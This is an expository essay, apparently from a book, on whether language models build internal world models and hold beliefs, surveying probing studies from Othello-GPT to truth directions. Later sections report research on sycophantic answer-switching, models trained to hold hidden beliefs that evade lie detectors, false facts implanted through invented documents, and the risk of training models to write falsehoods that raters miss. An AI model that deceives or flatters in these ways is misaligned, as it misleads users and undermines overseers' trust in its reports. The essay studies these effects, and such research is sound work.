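Even if a model's words refer to nothing, the model might still keep track of the situation a text describes. Someone who follows a chess game in a newspaper that prints only the moves can work out where the pieces stand. Bender and colleagues denied that language models do anything of this kind. Researchers can test this most easily when they know exactly what situation the text describes, so many of the best experiments use board games, short programs, street maps and planetary orbits.

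### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) wrote each game as a list of the squares played, such as C4 or H6. They trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next square. They gave it no information about the rules or the board, including which squares were neighbours.

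The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It can't have done this by memorising games. Li and colleagues chose one of Othello's four possible first moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, and the network still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

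They then trained probes to read from the network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe trained on a network with random parameters. The probes were small neural networks themselves, so they might have worked out the board from traces of the moves. If so, they should have done much better on the random network, whose activity also carries such traces.

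To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited its activity until the probe read one disc, say a white one on E6, as black. Changing a disc changes which moves are legal, and the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Judging by that board, they counted two kinds of error: illegal moves among the network's top predictions and legal moves missing from them. The average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the network can't have been recalling positions from its training.

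This is strong evidence that next-token prediction can produce an internal model of something that never appears in the tokens, and that the network uses this model. But Othello is a favourable case, because the list of moves completely determines the board position and contains no mistakes. Ordinary text leaves out most of what it is about and is often wrong.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues had less success with linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the network's activity. A linear probe can do very little computing of its own, so when one succeeds, it is stronger evidence that the information is in the network. Their linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares, and the researchers concluded that the network represented the board in some more complicated way.

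Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the representation was simple after all. The network records whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly, while one for "black", "white" or "empty" classified roughly 75% correctly.

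Labelling discs "mine" or "the opponent's", as the network does, makes the rules simpler because both players have to trap the opponent's discs between their own. A rule stated in colours needs one version for Black and another for White. The network's labelling also explains why the earlier probes failed. A disc that is "mine" is black on odd-numbered moves and white on even-numbered ones, and a weighted sum can't make that switch. A probe may therefore fail only because researchers looked for the information in the wrong terms.

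This discovery also made the network's internal board easier to edit. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding a fixed list of numbers to the network's activity, which cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to the newer Qwen2.5, and found that all seven learned very similar features of the board.

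However, the network's internal board doesn't fully explain how it chooses moves. In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. They suspect that the network also uses shortcuts at that stage, since few squares are still empty and most of those are legal moves. Editing the internal board late in the game still changed the network's moves, so it seems to use both methods.

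A network can also represent the board without using it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a probe could read the board from an Othello network with only one layer, but that editing this representation did not change the network's moves in the expected way. Whether large models use such representations is also disputed. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Lepori and colleagues that if a model forms a representation of a small world from its prompt, it may be unable to use it in later predictions. The paper itself concludes that a few worked examples get the model to use the representation.

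### Programs for a robot

Bender and Koller argued that a model trained only on Java code could not learn what the programs do. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested a related claim with Karel, a teaching language in which programs steer a robot around a grid. Their programs used five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each of the 500,000 training examples showed five starting grids, the five grids a program had turned them into, and then the program itself. A 350-million-parameter transformer learned to predict this text. When it was given new pairs of grids, 92.4% of the programs it wrote produced the right results.

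The text showed the grids before the first command and after the last one, but never in between. Jin and Rinard trained probes on the model's activity as it wrote, to test whether it kept track of the robot partway through the program. The probes had to identify the robot's position, its direction and whether it was facing an obstacle. One kind of probe was 79% accurate, and a more powerful kind was 82% accurate.

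Jin and Rinard tested whether the model only kept a list of the commands, leaving the probe to learn to carry them out. They assigned the commands false meanings, so that "turn right", for example, meant "move". They then calculated where the robot would have been and trained new probes to read that from the same activity. If the probes were doing all the interpreting, they should have learned the false meanings as easily as the real ones. Instead, accuracy fell from 79% to 67% for the simpler probe and from 82% to 76% for the more powerful one.

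The drop shows that the model represented some of what the commands do, but not necessarily everything the probes could read. A probe that reaches 76% with the wrong meanings must be able to do a lot of interpreting itself. Jin and Rinard also argue that the model represents what the robot will do next, but the evidence is weak. Two commands ahead, the better probe was right 77% of the time, while assuming nothing would change was right 76% of the time. One command ahead, the probe did worse than that assumption.

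Jin and Rinard's model learned from examples of inputs and outputs by predicting tokens, much as Michael had argued a model could learn from unit tests. The training text included those examples, so the experiment doesn't refute the narrower claim that code without any examples is not enough.

### Places and dates

Othello games and Karel programs are very different from ordinary writing. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) studied Llama 2, a family of language models trained on two trillion tokens of general text. They ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through the models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activity. They scored the probes with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average location.

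For the largest model, R² was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for places in the United States and 0.36 for places in New York City, many of which are obscure. Similar probes for the year a historical figure died had an R² of 0.84.

These scores could be misleading. If the model represents only that Lyon is in France, a probe could still score well by learning where France is from its own training and putting every French place in the middle of the country. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes without any places from one country, then tested them on that country. On a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and lower is better, the average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but the wrong place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents location. They also found individual neurons that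 track location or date, which is better evidence because the probes didn't create those neurons.

This result fits Michael's point about the octopus, that text can teach a learner how things are arranged before it has encountered any of them. But Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a map is only part of a world model. A map of France shows where Lyon is, but it isn't enough to predict how a change, such as a collapsed bridge, would affect the drive from Paris.

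### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that a model can pass the usual tests and still have a highly incoherent internal model of its domain. Their example shows that making legal moves can be weak evidence of understanding a game. In a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, players take turns dropping discs into columns until the grid is full. A program that chooses columns at random, without keeping a record of the game, will suggest a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

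Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They wrote each route as text giving the start, the destination and then each direction to drive, such as north or east. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, another on routes that would be shortest in varying traffic, and a third on random routes. All three almost always chose a legal next turn. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time when given a start and destination it had not seen paired.

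The new test relies on the fact that a driver's past turns don't affect which roads are open ahead. Suppose routes *s*₁ and *s*₂ lead to the same intersection, and the destination is also the same. Then for every possible continuation *x*,

*s*₁ followed by *x* is valid if and only if *s*₂ followed by *x* is valid.

A model with a coherent map should treat the two routes alike. Vafa and colleagues sampled continuations that a model accepted after one route and checked whether it also accepted them after the other. They counted a continuation as accepted if the model gave every turn a probability above 1%. They also tested whether the models could distinguish routes that lead to different states. For this test, they took continuations that are valid after only one of the routes and counted how many the model accepted only after that route.

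| Training routes | Legal next turns | Location read by probe | Same-state test | Different-state test | Valid routes with 10% detours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest in varying traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

For the last column, the researchers replaced each turn with a random legal one 10% of the time and let the model continue. All three models produced valid routes at least 96% of the time without these detours, but the two trained on efficient routes almost always failed with them. A detour puts the car somewhere an efficient route would not have gone, and these models' training data contained few examples of how to continue from there.

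The models are more consistent than their same-state scores suggest, because a pair of routes fails if the model treats even one of 30 sampled continuations differently. If the samples were independent, a model that treated 93% of continuations alike would pass only about 11% of the time (0.93^30 ≈ 0.11). The detour results are easier to interpret, and they show that the inconsistency had serious consequences for two of the models.

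Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map that each model's routes implied. The map from the model trained on random routes had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. To rule out occasional mistakes as the only cause, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. Yet the model trained on random routes coped well with detours, and 97% of its routes were valid even when half its turns were replaced. An incoherent map therefore doesn't always make a model fragile, so it is best to test for fragility directly.

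Vafa and colleagues applied the same-state test to two of Li's Othello networks. The one trained on random games scored 98%, and the one trained on championship games scored 0%. The championship network had about 112,000 training games, compared with 20 million for the other, and strong players avoid most legal moves. So how well networks of the same design model a game can depend heavily on their training data.

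They also ran a version of the test on large language models, using puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the answer. But in 79% of cases where two sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, the researchers found a further statement that GPT-4 accepted after one set and rejected after the other. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so current models may not have this problem, but the result shows that it isn't limited to small networks.

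### Orbits with and without Newton

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two bodies that depends on their masses and weakens with the square of the distance between them, F ∝ m₁m₂/r². Newton's law also applies to things that don't move in ellipses, such as a falling apple. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

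They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, reasoning that a network that already represented masses and distances would learn this easily, but it did badly. When they used a program to search for the formula that best matched its outputs, they got a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One gave the force as the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass and did not include distance. A simple method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law all five times.

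Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. When they trained a network further to output the board, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. They concluded that such networks keep only enough information about the board to choose legal moves. This conflicts with Li's results less than it seems to, because whether a network "has the board" depends partly on whether one counts correct squares or correct whole boards. A probe that identifies 98.3% of squares correctly would get all 64 right only about a third of the time if its mistakes were independent (0.983^64 ≈ 0.33).

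*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the failure on orbits. The 2025 study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. To an untrained network, the tokens for two neighbouring positions are as unrelated as any other two tokens. Even after training, the network had only partly learned how the intervals were arranged, with an R² of 0.86. Without accurate positions, it couldn't calculate the distances it needed to calculate the force.

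Liu and colleagues instead trained small transformers on the coordinates as ordinary numbers, adding noise to make the networks more robust. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, probes could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the force only at about 0.9. With just two positions, probes could read the force better than the shape, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force.

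Newton's law explains the difference. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

A network that is given only the current and previous positions needs the acceleration to predict the next one accurately, and the acceleration is proportional to the force. A network that is given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. In this experiment, that gave better predictions.

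Liu and colleagues used a single planet and a fixed sun, and they probed their networks without intervening on them. But their experiment makes it unlikely that the 2025 result reflects a general limit on transformers or on learning by prediction. It also shows that a network can have a model of orbits without having found Newton's law. The network with 100 positions had something like Kepler's model, which works well unless something else, such as a passing star, pulls the planet off its ellipse.

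### Small networks and large language models

Apart from the studies of Llama 2 and GPT-4, these experiments used fairly small networks, most of which learned from a single kind of sequence. The taxi models learned only from intersections and turns. A large language model has also processed street names, guidebooks and descriptions of maps, and it can write down its position after each turn or run a route-finding program.

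For this reason, we can learn more about large models from the successes than from the failures. If a small network can learn to represent a board from lists of moves, nothing about next-token prediction prevents a large one from doing the same. A small network may fail because of its data, as with championship Othello, or its input format, as with the orbits, and a large model may not have either problem. The warning about tests also applies to large models, because correct next tokens are weak evidence of a coherent internal model in a network of any size.

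Vafa and colleagues also gave the orbit problem to three large models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and gave the size of the force at ten of them, labelled only as an "outcome". The models had to predict the outcomes at the other 440, and most of their answers were poor. They only had to notice that the outcome multiplied by the square of the distance is constant. All three could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, but it shows that a model can represent a law without using it where it would help.

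Anthropic found in 2025 that a large model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, used an internal representation of Texas to name the capital of the state that Dallas is in. When the researchers replaced the pattern for Texas with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This shows that it had combined two facts rather than simply repeating a word that often appears near "Dallas". The researchers also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model had a shortcut alongside the two-step method, much as Othello-GPT seems to have late in the game.

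### What "has a world model" should mean

The idea of a world model is much older than language models. Van Duijn and colleagues trace it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and use it to try out actions. In 1948, Edward Tolman showed that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked. The taxi detours similarly test whether a learner can manage away from the routes it was trained on.

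Researchers who study language models often use "world model" in a weaker sense, to mean that a model's internal states correspond to states of what the text describes. *From Tokens to States* (2026) treats language models as the most constrained special case of world models and cites Othello-GPT as the clearest evidence. The term is not very informative when used this broadly, so it is more useful to say which features of a domain a model represents, whether its output depends on them, and how far conditions can change before it goes wrong.

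By this standard, having a world model is a matter of degree, and the degree can vary between domains within the same system. Llama 2 represents the positions of countries much better than those of buildings in New York. The taxi model trained on shortest routes represents its location well enough for a probe to identify it 91% of the time, but that representation doesn't let the model recover from a wrong turn.

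LeCun uses the term more strictly, for a model that predicts the effects of actions and that an agent can use to choose between them. Othello-GPT partly meets this requirement, because each token in its input is a move and the network updates its representation of the board after each one. A programmer could give it several possible moves, use a probe to read the board that each would produce, and pick the best. But the network trained on random games doesn't compare moves in this way, and has learned nothing about which positions are good. The map in Llama 2 is further from meeting the requirement, because it represents where places are and not what anyone could do there.

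So Bender and colleagues were wrong if they meant that a system trained to predict tokens can't acquire any model of what the tokens describe. LeCun's claim that language models lack an adequate model of the physical world is harder to test with these experiments, because an Othello board, with 64 squares and a few exact rules, is much simpler to model than what happens when a robot picks up a wet glass.

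## What would count as a belief, and do models pass?

Othello-GPT keeps track of the board, but it would be odd to say it believes there is a white disc on E6. Whether any state inside a model counts as a belief depends on what beliefs are, and philosophers disagree about that.

On a representational account, such as the one Grzankowski and colleagues borrowed from Fodor, someone who believes that a shop shuts at six has an internal state that stands for this fact, and they use it when they reason and act. On a dispositional account, believing it means being disposed to behave and think in certain ways. The person would tell a friend that the shop shuts at six, infer that there is no point in setting out at ten to six, and be surprised to see customers inside at seven. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes a narrow version from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, on which believing something means being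 disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if the belief were true.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a broader version, which covers what a person would say, do, conclude and consciously feel. He describes someone who has only some of these dispositions as in between believing and not believing. If conscious feelings are essential, a model that isn't conscious can't have the full set, but we can still ask how many of the others it has.

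Suppose a model answers "no" when someone asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin. Someone else writes that their father is on warfarin and has a headache, and the model suggests ibuprofen. A representationalist would look inside the model to decide whether it believes the drugs are dangerous together. It has the belief if it stores that fact but failed to use it the second time, as a tired pharmacist might. But it may store no such fact, and have answered the first question correctly only because the question resembled a leaflet in its training data.

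A dispositionalist would say that the model partly believes the combination is dangerous, and that no hidden fact could settle the matter. To say more, a researcher would ask the question in a hundred different wordings and see which ones produce wrong answers. The son with the sick father has good reason to care most about those answers, but a developer who wants to fix the fault or predict the next one needs to know what the model stores.

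### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, accept that many accounts of belief require no internal representation. They look for one anyway, because the usual ways of finding out what people believe work badly on models. An economist can learn whether someone thinks rain or snow is more likely by offering a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows, but a model can't collect the dollar, and money may not motivate it. But researchers can read and edit everything inside a model, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for counting an internal representation as a belief. The examples below are partly theirs.

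| Standard | What it requires | Pass | Fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right where the model should know the answer | It marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true and "Penguins can fly" as false | It marks well-known facts as true about half the time |
| Coherence | It fits together logically and survives rewording | "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" get the same value | A sentence gets 0.9 and its negation gets 0.8 |
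| Uniformity | Researchers can read it in the same way on every subject | A probe trained on cities also works on plants | The pattern that marks truths about cities marks falsehoods about plants |
| Use | The model relies on it to decide what to write | After an edit marks "Umbrellas keep people dry" as false, the model recommends a newspaper in the rain | After the same edit, it still recommends the umbrella |

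All four come in degrees. Accuracy applies only to settled questions, since nobody can score a model on whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct. Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking instead whether a model's beliefs are reasonable, given its training data. They say this may be the better standard philosophically, because someone could train a model on lies, but reasonableness is much harder to test.

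Of the requirements, uniformity has the least to do with belief itself. A model that tracked the truth about cities in one way and about plants in another might still have beliefs about both. Herrmann and Levinstein call the requirement pragmatic, because a representation that varied unpredictably from one subject to the next would be of little use to anyone trying to read it.

### A probe trained on consistency

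Researchers need statements already labelled true or false to train an ordinary truth probe. Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They wanted a method that could find what a model "knows" even when its output is false and people can't tell. Their idea was that truth has a logical structure few other features share, since a statement and its negation can't both be true.

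They took yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and gave the model each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They recorded the model's internal activity each time. From all the "Yes" recordings they subtracted the "Yes" average, and likewise for "No", so that the probe couldn't simply detect which word came last. The probe then turned each recording into a probability that the answer was true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". They trained it to make this quantity small:

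loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the two probabilities is close to zero. Here are four possible outputs for the question about cats:

| *p*⁺ ("Yes") | *p*⁻ ("No") | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
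| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last row has the lowest loss, although it corresponds to the wrong answer, that cats are not mammals. The formula contains no information about which answer is right. The researchers therefore scored each probe's answers both as given and with true and false swapped, then kept the higher score, so no probe could score below 50%.

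The probe was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions. The answer the model gave the higher probability, after a correction for bias, was right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the real ones. Most models' accuracy held up, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA did not fall, which suggests that the model still contained the right answers.

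Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tried the method on LLaMA 30b, using plain sentences and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes had very low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. In one layer, the average output was 0.990 for sentences without a negation and 0.012 for sentences with one. The probe had learned to detect negation, despite the step meant to prevent this.

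They also tested probes trained on labelled statements, following a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. These classified about 82% of scientific statements correctly, but at most 41% of the negated versions. Guessing would have got half right, so the probes had apparently learned something that stays the same when "not" is added. They might have learned whether the words in a sentence belong together, as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" do. Adding negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53–60%.

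Levinstein and Herrmann think the consistency method has a deeper problem that a better way of hiding the word "not" wouldn't fix, because other features are just as consistent as truth. Suppose 95% of people believe that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, and the rest believe that they can't. A probe for popular opinion would give 0.95 to the sentence and 0.05 to its negation. These add up to 1 and the loss is only 0.0025, but the sentence is false. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves more generally that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency conditions. So once we have a candidate for a belief-like representation, we should require it to be coherent, but we can't identify the candidate by its coherence.

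### Truth directions

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, went back to labelled statements but chose them more carefully. They used short, uncontroversial sentences about cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and included negations. They ran these through Llama 2 models and averaged the internal activity separately for the true and false sentences. Subtracting the false average from the true one gives a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow pointing from false to true, which researchers call a truth direction.

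The direction that separates true from false sentences in a model's activations might instead track how likely the text is. Negated sentences help to rule this out, because the likely ones can be false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the largest model gives France the highest probability of any country. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text, and these did worse than chance on some of the datasets where truth and likelihood diverge. By contrast, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95% of the sentences about Spanish words as true or false in the two larger models.

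They then gave the model two example statements, each followed by "TRUE" or "FALSE", and a new statement about a Spanish word to label. They added the arrow to the model's internal activity as it processed a false statement, and subtracted the arrow as it processed a true one. They scored the effect of this intervention on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labelled true ones, or the reverse. For example, if the model's average leaning towards "TRUE" were normally −0.8 for false statements and +0.8 for true ones, an intervention that raised the −0.8 to +0.56 would score 1.36 / 1.6 = 0.85.

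| Sentences used to find the arrow | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities, with negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Number comparisons | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

(13B and 70B are models with 13 and 70 billion parameters.)

An arrow found from sentences about cities can thus make a model mislabel sentences about Spanish. This is good evidence that the model uses the representation, at least when it is labeling statements. But the likelihood arrow, in the last row of the table, also had a large effect, and Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain why. Truth and likelihood are closely correlated in the sentences about Spanish, so some of the effect in the other rows may come from likelihood too. They also couldn't separate "true" from "commonly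 believed", because all their true sentences were both.

### How far the directions generalise

Newer studies have tested where truth directions stop working. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France". They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true sentence above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. On negated sentences, the early-layer probes scored close to 0, ranking the false sentence higher in almost every pair, but by the middle layers the probes handled negation well. Researchers looking at different layers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same kind of model.

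The direction also failed when a statement had to be worked out, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. Arithmetic with several operations caused similar problems.

It isn't clear how much this counts against the models having beliefs. Most people have no belief about whether (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) is 13 until they do the sum, and a small model reading the sum once may not have done it. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers, which would have helped. They also tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

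*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, using five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but almost all of them failed on what the paper calls sycophantic lying, with scores of about 0.55. For this test, the researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and favoured a different answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer.

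But a model that changes its answer when someone with a doctorate in mathematics disagrees may be deferring to the expert, as a student might, rather than lying. If so, a probe should not mark the new answer as one the model takes to be false. The researchers treat the first answer as the model's true belief, which assumes that the user's note gave it no reason to change its answer.

Ying and colleagues could still find a direction that worked for everything, including the sycophantic cases, by training on all the sets together. But when they pushed the model's activity along this direction, its answers got slightly worse. Pushing along a direction specific to one subject made the model more confident in the right answers. So the model may not use the most uniform representation of truth they found, and the representations it does use are less uniform. Herrmann and Levinstein wanted a single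 representation that is both uniform and used by the model.

A probe's success also depends heavily on its training data. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that probes on medical questions mostly still worked when the language changed between formal and informal, but not under negation or on a different collection of questions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that if a model always gives the answer its instructions prescribe, a probe trained on that behaviour can't distinguish the true answer from the prescribed one. The probe can therefore fail even when the true answer could still be read from the model's internal state.

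The hardest test would use models that definitely believe the opposite of what they write. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and checked for those beliefs in the reasoning the models wrote before answering. Detectors based on internal activity had worked on models that were told to lie, but did much worse on these 13. A judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up there. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

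### Implanting a false fact

Researchers can try to create a belief in a model, rather than look for one it already has, and see how that belief behaves. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as a made-up account of a recent news event. Others were absurd, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. One of the 24 claims was that people normally bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F.

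They compared three methods. The first placed persuasive instructions asserting the claim before the conversation. The second used a program called AlphaEdit to alter the parameters that link "cake" to "350 °F". The third trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if the claim were true and mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

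Then they measured how deeply the model held the belief. They asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They told it that someone had trained it on something false and that it should answer from first principles, and they had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Finally, they used truth probes to test whether the model represented the claim as it represents true statements.

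AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. The instructions worked in the oven and bakery examples, but the model often gave up the claim when challenged. The model trained on invented documents used the claim in its work and usually defended it, unless the claim was absurd. Letting a reasoning model think for longer made almost no difference. In one case, the model mentioned that 350 °F was common advice but still settled on 450 °F.

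Standard truth probes scored claims from the instructions about as true as claims from the invented documents, although the model dropped those from the instructions much more readily. Such a probe may therefore detect what the model is treating as true at the moment rather than what it would stand by. A stricter probe, trained to catch implanted falsehoods, could still distinguish most of the false claims from real knowledge, though not the most plausible ones. Even this doesn't show disbelief, because the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary text does, and the probe may have responded to that difference.

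The gravity model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but it identified the law as false when researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated it. This experiment reproduces the warfarin case. On the dispositional account, the model half believes the law. On the representational account, it may store both laws and use whichever one the task brings up, and the researchers would need to intervene on each to find out.

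Slocum and colleagues compare implanted claims with what the model learned in ordinary training. A sceptic who denies that the model ever believed anything can accept every result and say that the implanted claims have the same status as the old ones. But the sceptic then has to explain why a sentence about cakes affects the code the model writes for an oven and the budget it writes for a bakery, since merely repeating the sentence wouldn't have those effects.

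### Predicting decisions from one number

Dispositions are easier to test because nobody has to look inside the model. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether one number, a degree of belief, could predict how a model responds to many requests about the same case. The cases were patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a party game, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. The researchers gave the model 16 requests about each case, with 500 cases of each kind. Some requests were for a probability, and others were for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or take a bet at given odds.

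They estimated the model's degree of belief, *z*, from some of its responses and used it to predict the rest. If the instructions imply that the model should act whenever the probability is above a threshold τ, their formula for the probability of acting is

logit P(act) = α + β[logit(*z*) − logit(τ)],

where logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), and α and β are the same for every threshold and way of putting the question. A large β means that the model sticks closely to the threshold. Take α = 0, β = 4 and a threshold of one third. A model with *z* = 0.5 then acts about 94% of the time, and one with *z* = 0.2 about 6% of the time. (These values are invented.)

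For highly capable models, the estimated belief ranked held-out responses correctly in 80% to 95% of comparisons. It did much worse for weaker models. The predictions for the best models also held up on types of request and whole domains that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the formula. Using two hidden numbers instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

This is the best evidence that the strongest models have the stability a dispositional account of belief requires, but the account requires more than stability. A simple kidney-risk calculator that computed a probability and compared it with a threshold would do perfectly on this test, and few people would say it believes anything about the patient. A model can do much more with its estimate than the calculator can, such as explain it to the patient or revise it after reading a new blood test, but the 16 requests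 mostly don't test this.

### Does belief have to aim at truth?

Philosophers often say that belief aims at truth. If Maria finds out that her train leaves at nine, she can't go on believing that it leaves at ten, although she can still imagine it. Pretraining doesn't seem to work like this, since it rewards likely text whether or not it is true. Levinstein and Herrmann quote a 2022 version of this argument from Shanahan, who wrote that a bare language model "is not in the business of making judgements" and only models which words are likely to follow others.

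Some reply to the objection that a model "only predicts the next token" by arguing that a system's goal doesn't determine how it reaches that goal. An investor may care only about profit but still needs beliefs about which companies will do well. Likewise, a model may predict text better if it keeps track of what is true.

The reply shows that a predictor can be sensitive to truth, but it doesn't quite answer the objection. To continue a flat-Earth believer's essay, a model has to track the writer's beliefs more than the facts. Truth is one of many things that are useful for a model to track, and pretraining gives it no special priority in determining what the model writes. The investor, by contrast, loses money when her beliefs are false, no matter who else shares them.

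Post-training can supply some of that authority, most clearly where a program checks the answers, because a popular mistake then gets no reward. Human ratings are less reliable. Burns and colleagues warned that rewarding answers that look true may teach a model to write falsehoods that raters can't detect. Ying and colleagues found signs that post-training also changes how models represent truth. Probes trained on facts, definitions, logic and fiction scored 0.74 on the sycophantic cases in the original Llama-70B, but only 0.62 after post-training. So post-training rewards both truth and agreeing with people, and the balance depends on the subject.

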